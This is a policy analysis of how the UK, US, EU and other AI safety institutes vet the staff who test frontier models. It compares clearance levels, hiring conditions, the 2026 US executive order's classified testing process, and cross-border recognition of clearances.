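Five years is the better guide because it matches the Home Office's figure. Two years is too short even for the lighter CTC: Abena Oppong-Asare, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that the recommended period for CTC was three years (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Servants*, 2025).

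None of these figures is an absolute minimum, because the Cabinet Office allows exceptions at every level if officers can find enough information to reach a decision. Two years might be the shortest stay after which the institute has got someone cleared, or the careers page might be wrong. An applicant with three years in Britain should still ask, since the answer could depend on where they lived before.

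### Can staff start before they are cleared?

Government policy discourages employers from requiring applicants to already hold a clearance, except for urgent short-term work. The institute follows this policy and offers to sponsor successful candidates, so most recruits to its vetted posts can expect to wait for clearance.

BPSS normally comes before a formal offer, so a new civil servant should have passed it by the first day. The main exception is for people who passed it in an earlier government job. Their new employer must confirm their identity and right to work, but may run any additional checks during their first three months.

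Clearances are more flexible. A department may appoint someone conditionally while vetting continues, provided it has assessed the risk. The institute's job advertisements suggest that practice differs between posts. "Appointment" to the three SC posts depends on the clearance, which implies that the clearance comes first. The research scientist's "continued employment" depended on earning DV, which implies that the scientist could start without it. The vetting service tells applicants not to leave their current job until they have both the clearance and a start date.

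It is unclear what the institute lets people see while they wait for clearance. BPSS is enough for OFFICIAL material, and an unreleased model does not have to be classified any higher, so a scientist waiting for DV could in principle be testing one within a week. A careful manager would start the newcomer on models that anyone can download, since these offer plenty of useful work. The manager would hold back developers' safeguard designs until the DV result came in.

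Early starts also make refusals harder to handle. If a candidate fails vetting after a provisional offer, they can't take up the post and the institute has lost only time, but an employee who fails may already have learned things the institute can't take back. Employees can also appeal, first within the department and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, while outside applicants can't. During an appeal, managers would have to decide how much work to give a colleague whom the assessor has just judged a risk.

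### Specialists who have just arrived

The institute sponsors visas for technical staff, so it presumably expects to hire some people who have lived in Britain only briefly or not at all. A researcher who moved to London when the institute opened reached the usual residence threshold for CTC in November 2026, and would reach it for SC in November 2028 and for DV in November 2033. Nationality rules are separate from these residence thresholds.

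People new to the UK can still pass BPSS. British criminal-record services cannot access foreign records, so the employer must obtain a police check from abroad. It can also ask overseas employers or universities for references. If part of the check cannot be completed, the employer may reject the applicant or accept the risk and hire them. The standard mentions limited UK residence as a case where accepting the risk may be appropriate.

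Clearance is also possible, but not assured. For SC, officers can check criminal and security records in other countries when they think it necessary. How much they learn depends on how far the other government cooperates and whether they trust its answer. According to *Vetting explained*, they pay particular attention to time spent in countries that have difficult relations with Britain. An engineer who spent the past decade in Canada presumably has a better chance than one who spent it in Russia.

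A clean result is also weaker evidence about a newcomer to the UK. British credit agencies and MI5 may have almost no records on someone who arrived last year, and a lack of records looks much like a clean record. The institute could learn more from former colleagues and supervisors, whom officers routinely question for DV but not for SC.

These limits may explain why CTC is only a preference in the standard text. Requiring CTC would usually exclude anyone who has lived in the UK for less than three years, including researchers the institute had recruited from developers in California, and requiring SC would exclude more people.

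### Is the wait worth it?

A few years ago, the delays alone were reason enough not to require heavier vetting. The vetting service completed only 7% of DV cases within 95 days in April 2022, and only 15% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days that September. By November 2022, it was completing 54% of DV cases and 36% of CTC and SC cases within those times, still far below the 85% target. DV renewals were then taking 255 days on average, so some people kept their access well past their review date.

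The head of the service has since written in Civil Service World's *Vetting better* that it had cleared the backlogs without lowering its standards. Dan Jarvis, the responsible minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that the service was consistently meeting its targets, according to Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025).

Outsiders can't check whether the vetting service is meeting its targets. When an MP asked what share of CTC and SC cases had met the 25-day mark in each of the past six months, Jarvis replied only that the service was meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). The following April, Jarvis said the government does not disclose detailed performance data (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). Meeting an 85% target also leaves up to 15 in every 100 cases running late. The Institute for Government still warns that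 DV can take more than six months, which is possible even if the service is meeting its targets.

Vetting delays matter more when the work moves quickly. The UK institute tested more than 30 models in roughly its first two years, which is more than one a month. A recruit who waited 25 days for Security Check (SC) clearance would miss about one model. One who waited six months for Developed Vetting (DV) would miss about seven, and an experienced researcher with an offer from an AI developer might take it rather than wait.

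The benefit to the institute is harder to measure, because vetting at entry misses many insiders. SC adds little to CTC except a credit check, and money now motivates a minority of known American spies. Some of SC's practical value may come from the reporting duties that follow clearance. DV offers considerably more, because the vetting officer asks directly about loyalties, relationships and sources of pressure, then compares the answers with what referees say.

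On these figures, SC seems worth the wait for anyone who will learn about unfixed weaknesses in developers' safeguards. If the institute required it for access to that material rather than for starting work, the delay would cause very little disruption. A department could also ask the vetting service to speed up to 3% of its requests, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. The institute is a small part of its ministry, so that allowance might cover many of its recruits.

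DV is harder to justify outside the posts that need TOP SECRET material. It keeps a specialist from the main part of the job for half a year, and its residence rule excludes almost everyone who has recently moved to Britain. A little-known intermediate level, the Enhanced Security Check, is an option for the most sensitive safeguards work. It includes a detailed interview and a full financial review, but normally no interviews with referees. The government reserves it for agreed roles, some of which qualify because they give access to certain information systems. A post with access to several developers' safeguard designs would be a reasonable candidate.

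Neither SC nor its enhanced version solves the problem of vetting a talented researcher who has just moved to Britain, because the researcher has too short a record there for an officer to check. The institute can hire such a person on BPSS and foreign police checks, and refusing in every case would be a mistake. But it should give the newcomer access in stages, starting with public models and adding one developer's unreleased model at a time, until their British record is long enough to check.

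## What security checks apply at the US centre, and what did 2026 change?

The US centre employs only American citizens, so it has less trouble than the UK institute with vetting recent arrivals. Its main difficulty is that it belongs to NIST, a laboratory that does mostly unclassified work, but the government began to classify part of the testing in 2026. Some staff now need very high clearances, while others seem to need none.

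### How agencies grade a post

American agencies assess a job before they vet the person who will do it. They rate its risk as low, moderate or high, based on how much harm a bad employee could do to the agency's work or the public. They also rate its sensitivity, which is how much harm that employee could do to national security. At the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, the hiring manager answers an automated questionnaire about the duties, and the human resources office validates the result.

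According to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, every critical-sensitive or special-sensitive post is automatically high risk, and every noncritical-sensitive post is at least moderate risk. ClearanceJobs (2014), a recruitment site for people with clearances, matches each sensitivity level to a type of classified access. The government has since renamed the investigations that the site lists, so the table instead shows the forms that traditionally start them.

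| Grade of post | Risk | Classified access | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | Low | None | SF-85 |
| Non-sensitive, public trust | Moderate or high | None | SF-85P |
| Noncritical-sensitive | Moderate or high | Secret | SF-86 |
| Critical-sensitive | High | Top Secret | SF-86 |
| Special-sensitive | High | Top Secret with SCI | SF-86 |

Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence material that only people approved for a particular subject may see. A Top Secret clearance with access to SCI is usually written TS/SCI.

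For a low-risk post, investigators mostly search records and write to former employers. For a Top Secret post, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, and the applicant answers detailed questions on the SF-86 about foreign contacts, money and drugs.

To make a public trust decision, an agency judges whether someone is honest and reliable enough for a job in which they could do serious damage, such as handling public money. The decision does not give them access to classified information, even though the investigation for a high-risk public trust post can be more thorough than the one for a Secret clearance.

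Federal rules also let an agency designate a post as sensitive if its holder could damage national security, even if the job requires no access to classified material. The centre could therefore order a national security investigation of someone with unclassified knowledge of unrepaired weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. The UK institute could use SC in the same way.

Another advantage of the heavier grades is continuous vetting, which has largely replaced the government's old five-year reviews of cleared staff. Automated searches of criminal, financial and other records can prompt a new inquiry at any time, so the government is more likely to notice if someone's circumstances change in their third year than it was under the system Herbig and Wiskoff criticised in 2002.

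### What the centre asks for

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September 2026, requires employees to be US citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. It does not mention clearances. It also shows that none of the centre's six teams was hiring.

Individual vacancies give more detail. NIST published all of those below under the centre's previous name, CAISI.

| Role | Main work | Clearance among the conditions |
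|---|---|---|
| Senior cyber offence specialist | Tests of models' hacking ability, using knowledge of real attackers | Current TS/SCI |
| Chemical and biological evaluation lead | Tests of language models, shared with other agencies | Current TS/SCI |
| Evaluator of biological AI models | Tests of models that design or predict biological molecules | None listed |
| Agent security researcher | Jailbreaks and the hijacking of AI agents | None listed |
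| Applied systems scientist | AI in workplaces and other real settings | None listed |

NIST said applicants for the cyber specialist job had to hold the clearance already because the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". It used the same wording for the chemical and biological lead.

The other three vacancies set more ordinary conditions. NIST required the evaluator of biological models, the agent security researchers and the applied systems scientist to be suitable for federal employment, pass a drug test, and file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. These conditions would fit a public trust post, though they don't rule out a higher grade or a clearance later.

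The missing clearance requirement is probably significant, because NIST lists one when it wants one. It required the successful candidate for a job reviewing the security risks of its research collaborations to "obtain and maintain" a Top Secret clearance. That employee can apparently get the clearance after being selected, but the centre's cyber specialist can't.

The division resembles the one at the UK institute, where the level of vetting seems to depend on contact with classified work. Agent security researchers look for jailbreaks and work with company researchers on testing exercises. They may well learn how to defeat a developer's safeguards, which could be more useful to a criminal than much of what the cyber specialist reads in intelligence reports.

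Requiring an existing clearance also limits applications to a small pool of people. Most people with TS/SCI got it in the armed forces, at an intelligence agency or with a defence contractor, and few engineers at AI companies have ever needed it. British policy discourages such requirements except for urgent short-term work. The American centre had a stronger reason than most employers to require a clearance, since it wanted someone who could start on intelligence material at once.

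NIST also offered no higher salary for the clearance. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) and *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) both gave a range of $121,785 to $197,200. NIST filled both jobs under a special authority for occupations in which it has a "severe shortage of candidates".

Besides employees, guest researchers and nonprofit collaborators may work with the centre, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025. How the centre checks these people is not public. The entry requirement can be light elsewhere in NIST. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate*, an advertisement for a NIST research post on AI in cybersecurity, requires candidates to be eligible for a Commerce Department background check for access to the building.

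New employees may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. This gives managers an easy way to let go of someone they have come to distrust. It could also push out good people who have just spent a year learning where several companies' safeguards fail.

### Classified work in an open laboratory

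NIST's usual work depends on openness, because a measurement method is of little use as a standard unless other laboratories can check it. The applied systems scientist's duties include writing research papers and publicising findings in blog posts. Classified work needs approved rooms, separate computers and staff with security clearances at every stage, including those who maintain the machines.

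This is awkward for a small team. If the chemical and biological lead learns from an intelligence report that a terrorist group is stuck on one step in making a toxin, the lead will want to know whether a new model can help with that step. A colleague without clearance can't run the test if the question would reveal what the intelligence agencies know, so the lead must either do the work alone or hide the question among many others.

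Classified testing is also difficult because the models usually run on the developer's computers, where the company's engineers might be able to read a tester's prompts. A classified question can't go to an ordinary company server, so either the developer must run the model on a system approved for classified material, or the government must have a copy on one of its own. A government copy would give officials access to the model's weights for the first time, as far as outsiders know.

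Trump issued new rules for classified government computers on 12 June 2026, in memorandum NSPM-12. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) makes the heads of civilian agencies accountable for classified material on their systems. It also requires agencies to keep an inventory of those systems and report serious incidents. These duties would apply to any classified computers NIST runs for the centre.

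NSPM-12 does not address vetting for AI testers. Its main staffing provision lets the National Security Agency (NSA) lend staff to the office of the federal chief information officer to help oversee civilian agencies. More usefully for the centre, Trump ordered a report within 90 days on cloud computing for civilian agencies at the Secret, Top Secret and TS/SCI levels. Such a cloud service could eventually give cleared testers somewhere to do their work.

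### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Ten days before that memorandum, Trump signed the order that made these problems urgent. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention the centre.

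Under the process, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd reads the order as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate, although the text doesn't clearly give that choice to the director alone.

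Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as power grid operators, may get the model well before the public does, so government testers, who would get it first, could have to keep it secret for more than a month. News reports often wrongly describe the period as 30 days before public release.

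The Federal Register text makes this access subject to suitable rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, "insider-risk" and intellectual property, and on what officials may use or disclose. The order doesn't mention insider risk anywhere else, and it doesn't define the term or set a level of vetting. Because the rules apply to access that developers give the government, they are probably meant to protect developers from careless or dishonest officials.

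The order would give developers little help if an official leaked their information, because its closing provisions state that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government or its employees. A company would have to rely on other laws and on any agreement it had signed. Companies can also decline to take part, because the order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

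More people will handle sensitive material under the order, however they are vetted. The order sets up a clearinghouse where the Treasury, NSA, CISA and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. It also describes a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

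### The unpublished framework

The framework for this access was due by 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said it was complete by then. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was less sure that the text was final because attendees mentioned a further event.

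The White House decided to show the details of its AI testing framework only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). No list of signatories is public, and attending the August meeting doesn't show that a company agreed to anything. The companies joined a separate voluntary safety pact with Trump that September, but ABC News noted that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the pact.

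What is known of the insider-risk terms comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that during the 30-day review:

- "employees would be limited from accessing models";
- the models would stay in high-security environments;
- detailed logs would record who used them.

It isn't clear whose employees these are. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says the phrase seems to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the government is asking companies to guard against their own insiders at least as much as companies are asking it to guard against officials. That would be reasonable, because a developer has far more people close to an unreleased model than the government does. But it would not explain how the officials are vetted.

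The logs are the most promising of the reported terms. They can show that a tester is copying too much or signing in at odd hours, behaviour that no background check could predict. They help only if someone reads them, and it is unknown whether the developer, the government or both would do so.

In September another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document. Companies may therefore have had trouble remembering the terms. Sources still didn't know who would review the models or have access to them, and they complained that the definition of a covered model was so loose that it in effect left developers to recognize one themselves.

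That is a poor basis for managing insider risk. A company can't check whether the government has followed a rule on access if the company's lawyers are working from memory, and a new official can't easily follow a rule that few colleagues have read. The White House could publish a minimum level of vetting for testers now without revealing how the agencies measure hacking ability, which there may be good reasons to hide.

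Two of the reported choices reduce the harm an insider could cause. The framework covers only closed models, and officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release rather than early ones. Leaked information about a nearly finished model loses much of its commercial value within weeks.

### The halt to publication

Within a week of the order, officials had told the centre to pause its public reports, its main public outlet, while the government put the order into practice, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials, who included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing and share its results within government.

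Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. Senator Budd raised a different objection in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible". Congress was asking about the missing reports again in August, according to ABC News, and publication hadn't resumed by November.

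Detailed findings can help attackers, so the officials' worry is understandable. But a blanket halt also covers low-risk findings, such as a comparison of how well Chinese and American models write software. It keeps all the findings secret for longer, which gives an insider more to sell. It also does not reduce the risk from people who already know the results, whose background checks have not changed since May.

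That group has probably grown. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre around April, roughly when the administration dismissed Collin Burns as the centre's director. In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Senior officials in these offices generally have high clearances, but they may have no reason to know how to jailbreak a particular company's model.

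### Too few cleared people

Classified testing needs people who understand frontier models and hold a clearance, and each requirement makes the other harder to meet. The NSA and its contractors have many cleared hackers, but AI companies can pay specialists much more than $197,200, the top of NIST's pay range. An engineer without a clearance can get one, but a Top Secret clearance often takes months, and the engineer may take another job while waiting.

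CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the classified process, had roughly 250 recruits waiting for clearance in September 2026. Some of those jobs surely have nothing to do with AI, but an agency that can't get its own recruits cleared promptly is unlikely to have many people to spare for a new kind of testing. The order directs the government's personnel office to widen the routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists, which may only lengthen the queue unless vetting speeds up too.

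The review window is 30 days, so if a clearance took six months, a tester who applied on the day a model arrived would get it five months after the review ended. Agencies must therefore clear people before they know which models are coming. They can sometimes grant interim clearances, but these require only a partial check, which is a weak basis for showing someone the most dangerous models.

The centre can avoid the wait for clearance by requiring candidates to be cleared already, as it did for its cyber specialist. These hires come from other agencies and contractors, so they do not add to the total number of cleared experts. An expert who moves from the NSA to the centre leaves a gap at the NSA, which now has to set the threshold for covered models.

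### Should cleared agencies do the testing?

The case for moving the work is strongest for cyber-attacks. The NSA knows which methods foreign hackers use, and its testers could design tests around flaws that are still secret. It already has approved rooms and computers, and its staff go through the strictest checks and are vetted continuously afterwards. Budd, who wants the centre to keep its role, calls the agency's expertise "world-class". Leaking classified results is also a serious crime, which may deter some people who would break a confidentiality agreement.

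Those checks can fail. Ronald Pelton of the NSA and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency both passed the vetting of their day, and both spied for foreign governments. A clearance also does little to stop a tester from later taking one company's know-how to a better-paid job at a rival. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the framework to face closer questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, so security agencies might learn more than the centre does.

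Secrecy could also slow repairs. When the centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day because its engineers were free to hear the details. If the same finding were classified, the agency would have to find a cleared engineer at the company or declassify enough of it to be useful. The NSA also has a reason to keep a few flaws secret, because it sometimes exploits unrepaired ones to spy on foreign computers.

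Outsiders would also have less chance to catch mistakes. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on faith in an institution. When testing is classified, the public has to take much of it on such faith. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, similarly criticised governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

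On balance, the NSA should run the tests that depend on secret intelligence, and the centre should keep the rest. Most questions about jailbreaks, reliability or general ability don't require classified material, and most of the people best at answering them lack clearances. But the centre should grade every post that involves unrepaired weaknesses in safeguards as at least noncritical-sensitive, so that anyone who holds one undergoes a national security investigation even if they never handle Secret information.

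It should also nominate some of its current staff for Top Secret clearance now, instead of advertising only for people who have it. Its current staff already know the models and can continue unclassified tests while they wait.

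## How do other countries' institutes vet staff, and do governments accept each other's checks?

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, and its powers extend to model weights. But its published job conditions rely on citizenship, references and promises of confidentiality rather than security clearances. Governments accept each other's clearances only for classified material, and much of what AI testers learn is information that belongs to companies.

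### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them, and fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

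The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it during an evaluation. The office can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The same regulation lets the Commission make a developer switch off logs that would record the testers' activity, if the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality requires it. This keeps the developer from seeing the test questions, but it also removes a record of what testers copy. In that case, the Commission needs to keep its own logs and have someone other than the testers read them.

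EU staff may see fewer unreleased models than their British counterparts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Early knowledge of a launch would then be a smaller risk in Brussels, but a model's weights and knowledge of weaknesses in its safeguards stay valuable after release.

### Contract staff and seconded officials

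The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July 2026 and about 40 in September. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for roughly 40 more posts during 2027, budget permitting, mainly in the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

Some of these recruits would run model evaluations. The Commission wants people who know about jailbreaks, the protection of model weights, and chemical and biological risks. Applicants must be EU citizens, have completed any compulsory military service and provide character references. The posts are also subject to rules on conflicts of interest. The call does not mention a security clearance for any of the posts.

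The Commission might still require a clearance after hiring someone, but other EU employers state the requirement openly. According to the European Defence Agency's job advertisement *Information Security & Secure Communication Officer*, the agency's staff need a clearance and may lose their contracts if they don't get one by the end of probation.

Citizenship is a poor substitute for vetting. Kendall Myers and Ana Montes were American citizens when they spied on the United States for Cuba. An EU citizen may also have spent most of their working life outside the EU, and the call sets no minimum period of residence.

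The office also borrows officials, called seconded national experts, from national governments. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) describes a policy post in the AI Office whose duties could include investigating companies and conducting evaluations. The expert's home employer must be a public administration or an intergovernmental body or, in exceptional cases, another public body, a university or an independent research institute, so a developer can't send its own engineer this way.

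This rule prevents one kind of divided loyalty, but another remains because a seconded expert will usually go back to a government that may want its own country's AI company to succeed. The Commission binds secondees to confidentiality and loyalty during the posting, but it can't stop a home ministry from asking them questions afterwards.

The notice requires a clearance only for staff posted to an EU delegation, the EU's equivalent of an embassy. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025), for a post in the office's innovation policy unit, repeats the condition. A secondee could therefore help evaluate a frontier model in Brussels without this clearance.

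National governments put forward candidates for secondment to the Commission and may already have vetted them, but the 27 countries don't all run the same checks. The Commission's privacy statement for secondees, attached to *Dėl naujų darbo skelbimų persiuntimo* (2026) from Lithuania's Permanent Representation to the EU, lists the Commission's Security Directorate as a recipient of a secondee's data only if that person comes from outside the EU. The Commission's security officers may therefore not routinely check secondees who are EU citizens.

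### Contractors and independent evaluators

The AI Office pays outside contractors for part of its technical work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender with six parts, covering weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control over AI, manipulation, wider social risks, and software for testing AI agents. According to the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the contractors will build evaluation tools "private to the Commission", so the people who build them will know the test questions.

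The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors, so six organisations may hold parts of the work. They will model how someone might misuse AI to make such weapons and assess frontier models against those scenarios. The announcement does not mention how any of the six vets its staff.

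SecureBio already had a contract with the US centre for similar tests (SecureBio, 2026). Few organisations have the expertise, so it makes sense for one to do this work for two governments. But an employee who worked on both contracts would know both governments' unpublished biological tests, and one leak could spoil both sets.

For a formal evaluation, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to act on its behalf. Under its 2026 regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The experts declare their interests, promise confidentiality and maintain security protocols while they work. A developer can raise concerns about an expert's independence, and the Commission can end the appointment.

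These EU rules cover experts' ties to companies and how experts protect information. They don't cover debts, foreign contacts or the other subjects of a clearance interview. A British vetting officer would ask about those subjects, but might not ask about a consulting contract with a developer that ended last year.

### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 outside experts, most of whom work at universities, advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a serious risk. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, and some may carry out evaluations themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). In October they held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and on AI that improves itself.

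The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets a nationality quota for fair representation rather than security. At least four-fifths of members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country in that group may have more than three. The Commission lists 11 members from outside the group, including two each from the United States, Britain and Canada and one from China.

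During their two-year term, panel members can't work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations, so anyone can point out a link that a member forgot to mention, which would be impossible with a confidential vetting file.

The panel's best protection is that few members see company documents. To request information from a developer, the member leading the task must first get the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary. If it agrees, only that member and the colleagues appointed to help, normally two, may read the documents, and only for a limited time.

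Before the lead member gets access to the information, they must declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will protect it. The office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. But it bases that decision on what the member has submitted, so a member who meant to leak would only need to write a convincing description.

| Group | Nationality | Clearance in the published conditions | Rule on company ties |
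|---|---|---|---|
| Contract staff | EU citizens | None mentioned | Conflict-of-interest rules |
| Seconded national experts | Put forward by EU governments | Only for EU delegations | No secondment from companies |
| Independent evaluators | No quota | None mentioned | Review of at least the past 12 months |
| Scientific panel | At least 80% from the EU and three neighbours | None mentioned, but members must follow the rules on classified information | No job with a developer, and no contract that could affect independence |

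### A duty of secrecy in place of a clearance

The law's main protection for developers is Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). The duty covers trade secrets, source code and information important to national security. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it against cyber-attack and must delete it once they no longer need it.

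Article 78 requires an appropriate clearance only for inspectors who read the technical documents of certain high-risk AI systems developed by police, immigration or asylum authorities. Those documents stay on the authorities' premises. The article does not require a clearance to examine the weights of a frontier model. The Commission could require one itself, and it should do so before it first asks a developer for weights.

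Unlike a clearance, the legal duty clearly protects commercial information. The EU treaties also oblige officials to keep professional secrets after they leave. But the duty mainly helps after a leak, when the Commission can discipline or dismiss the person responsible. It doesn't help managers identify who is likely to break it.

### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

The four Asian and Canadian institutes have quite different hosts. Three are hosted outside a ministry, where ordinary civil service checks may not automatically apply to their staff.

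| Country | Host | Type of host | National vetting or secrecy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Public agency under the economy ministry | Secrecy laws of 2013 and 2024 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | State-funded research agency | Security regulations, with background investigations by the National Intelligence Service |
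| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | University | Official Secrets Act |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Ministry | Federal security screening |

Canada's rules are the closest to Britain's. Its lowest level of screening, reliability status, applies to people who handle ordinary government information. It resembles the British BPSS but adds a credit check. Canada's institute also funds research through CIFAR, a charity that supports academics. Those academics are not civil servants, so the institute would have to write any vetting requirement into their funding agreements.

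Hosting an institute at a university makes it easier to hire foreign researchers and publish results, but a tester may share an office with visiting students or also work on company-funded projects. Singapore can punish people who leak government information, including contractors, under its Official Secrets Act. That criminal law doesn't provide for vetting, so checks before hiring need a separate system.

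Company links are common in this group. South Korea's institute started alongside a consortium of companies, universities and research bodies. The first executive director of Japan's institute, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan, and Japanese public agencies often take secondees from business. An insurer has much less use for a developer's safeguard designs than a rival developer does, so an institute should consider a secondee's home company before deciding what they may read.

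Japan has changed its vetting the most. Its 2013 law protects secrets about defence, diplomacy, spying and terrorism. A second law, in force since May 2025, created a clearance for less sensitive government information about critical infrastructure and the supply of essential goods. The government wanted this clearance partly because Japanese companies were missing out on foreign projects that required cleared staff.

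The Cabinet Office investigates each candidate with their consent. It looks at links to espionage or sabotage, including the nationality of the candidate's relatives and anyone living with the candidate. It also looks at criminal convictions, past mishandling of information, drug and alcohol use, mental health and debts. The ministry that holds the information then decides whether to grant clearance. A clearance lasts up to ten years, and leaking the information is punishable by up to five years in prison.

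If Japanese testers found that a model could help someone shut down part of the electricity grid, a ministry could probably designate that finding under the 2025 system and restrict it to people with clearance. The system wouldn't automatically protect the model or the developer's safeguard designs, because it covers only information that the government holds and has designated.

### How one government accepts another's clearance

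Governments usually sign a security agreement before exchanging secrets. In it, they match their classification levels so that each knows how to store the other's documents. They promise to show the material only to cleared people who need it, and not to pass it to a third country without the owner's consent. Britain has such agreements with the United States, Japan and the EU, among others.

Even with the agreement in place, if a British official needs to read classified material in Tokyo, the British security authorities must send their Japanese counterparts an assurance about that person. It typically gives the official's name, nationality, clearance level and expiry date, and the purpose of the visit. The hosts can accept or refuse it, but they don't normally see the vetting file, so they have to trust that the British vetting was done well.

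An assurance is also narrower than a clearance. It covers only a stated visit or posting, and it lapses if the home government withdraws the person's clearance. A British tester who left to work for the Japanese government would have to go through Japan's vetting.

The EU relies internally on trust in national checks. Before a Commission employee can see its more sensitive classified material, the security authority of that person's own country investigates them, and the Commission then authorises access. Two employees may therefore hold the same EU authorisation after different national checks.

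Security agreements between governments apply to information that one of them has classified, and that government decides who else may have it. They don't cover a company's trade secrets, such as an unreleased model. The developer owns the model and shares it with one institute under a contract, so the institute needs the developer's permission to show it to a foreign partner, however well vetted the partner's staff are.

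A clearance also doesn't show whether a tester has commercial conflicts of interest that could put a developer's trade secrets at risk. If the UK assures Japan that a tester holds SC clearance, Japan still doesn't know what shares the tester owns or whether they have a pending job offer from the developer's rival. A partner institute would need to ask about those separately.

Article 78 of the AI Act partly solves this by letting the Commission and EU governments exchange confidential information, including trade secrets, with foreign regulators if both sides have signed an arrangement that guarantees enough protection. But when the British government founded its institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator, so it is unclear whether the institute qualifies.

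### A joint test, step by step

In autumn 2024, staff of the British and American institutes jointly tested the biological, cyber and software skills of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with its safeguards. They shared the findings with Anthropic before the model's release and published a report that November. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the safeguards they tested.

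Anthropic's secrets were now at risk at both the American and British institutes. If one institute shared a working jailbreak with the other, its own vetting could no longer protect the jailbreak from a leak by the other's staff. Today, an American citizen with a Top Secret clearance could send a finding to a British red team researcher who has passed only the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). British testers could also send findings to American officials they have never met.

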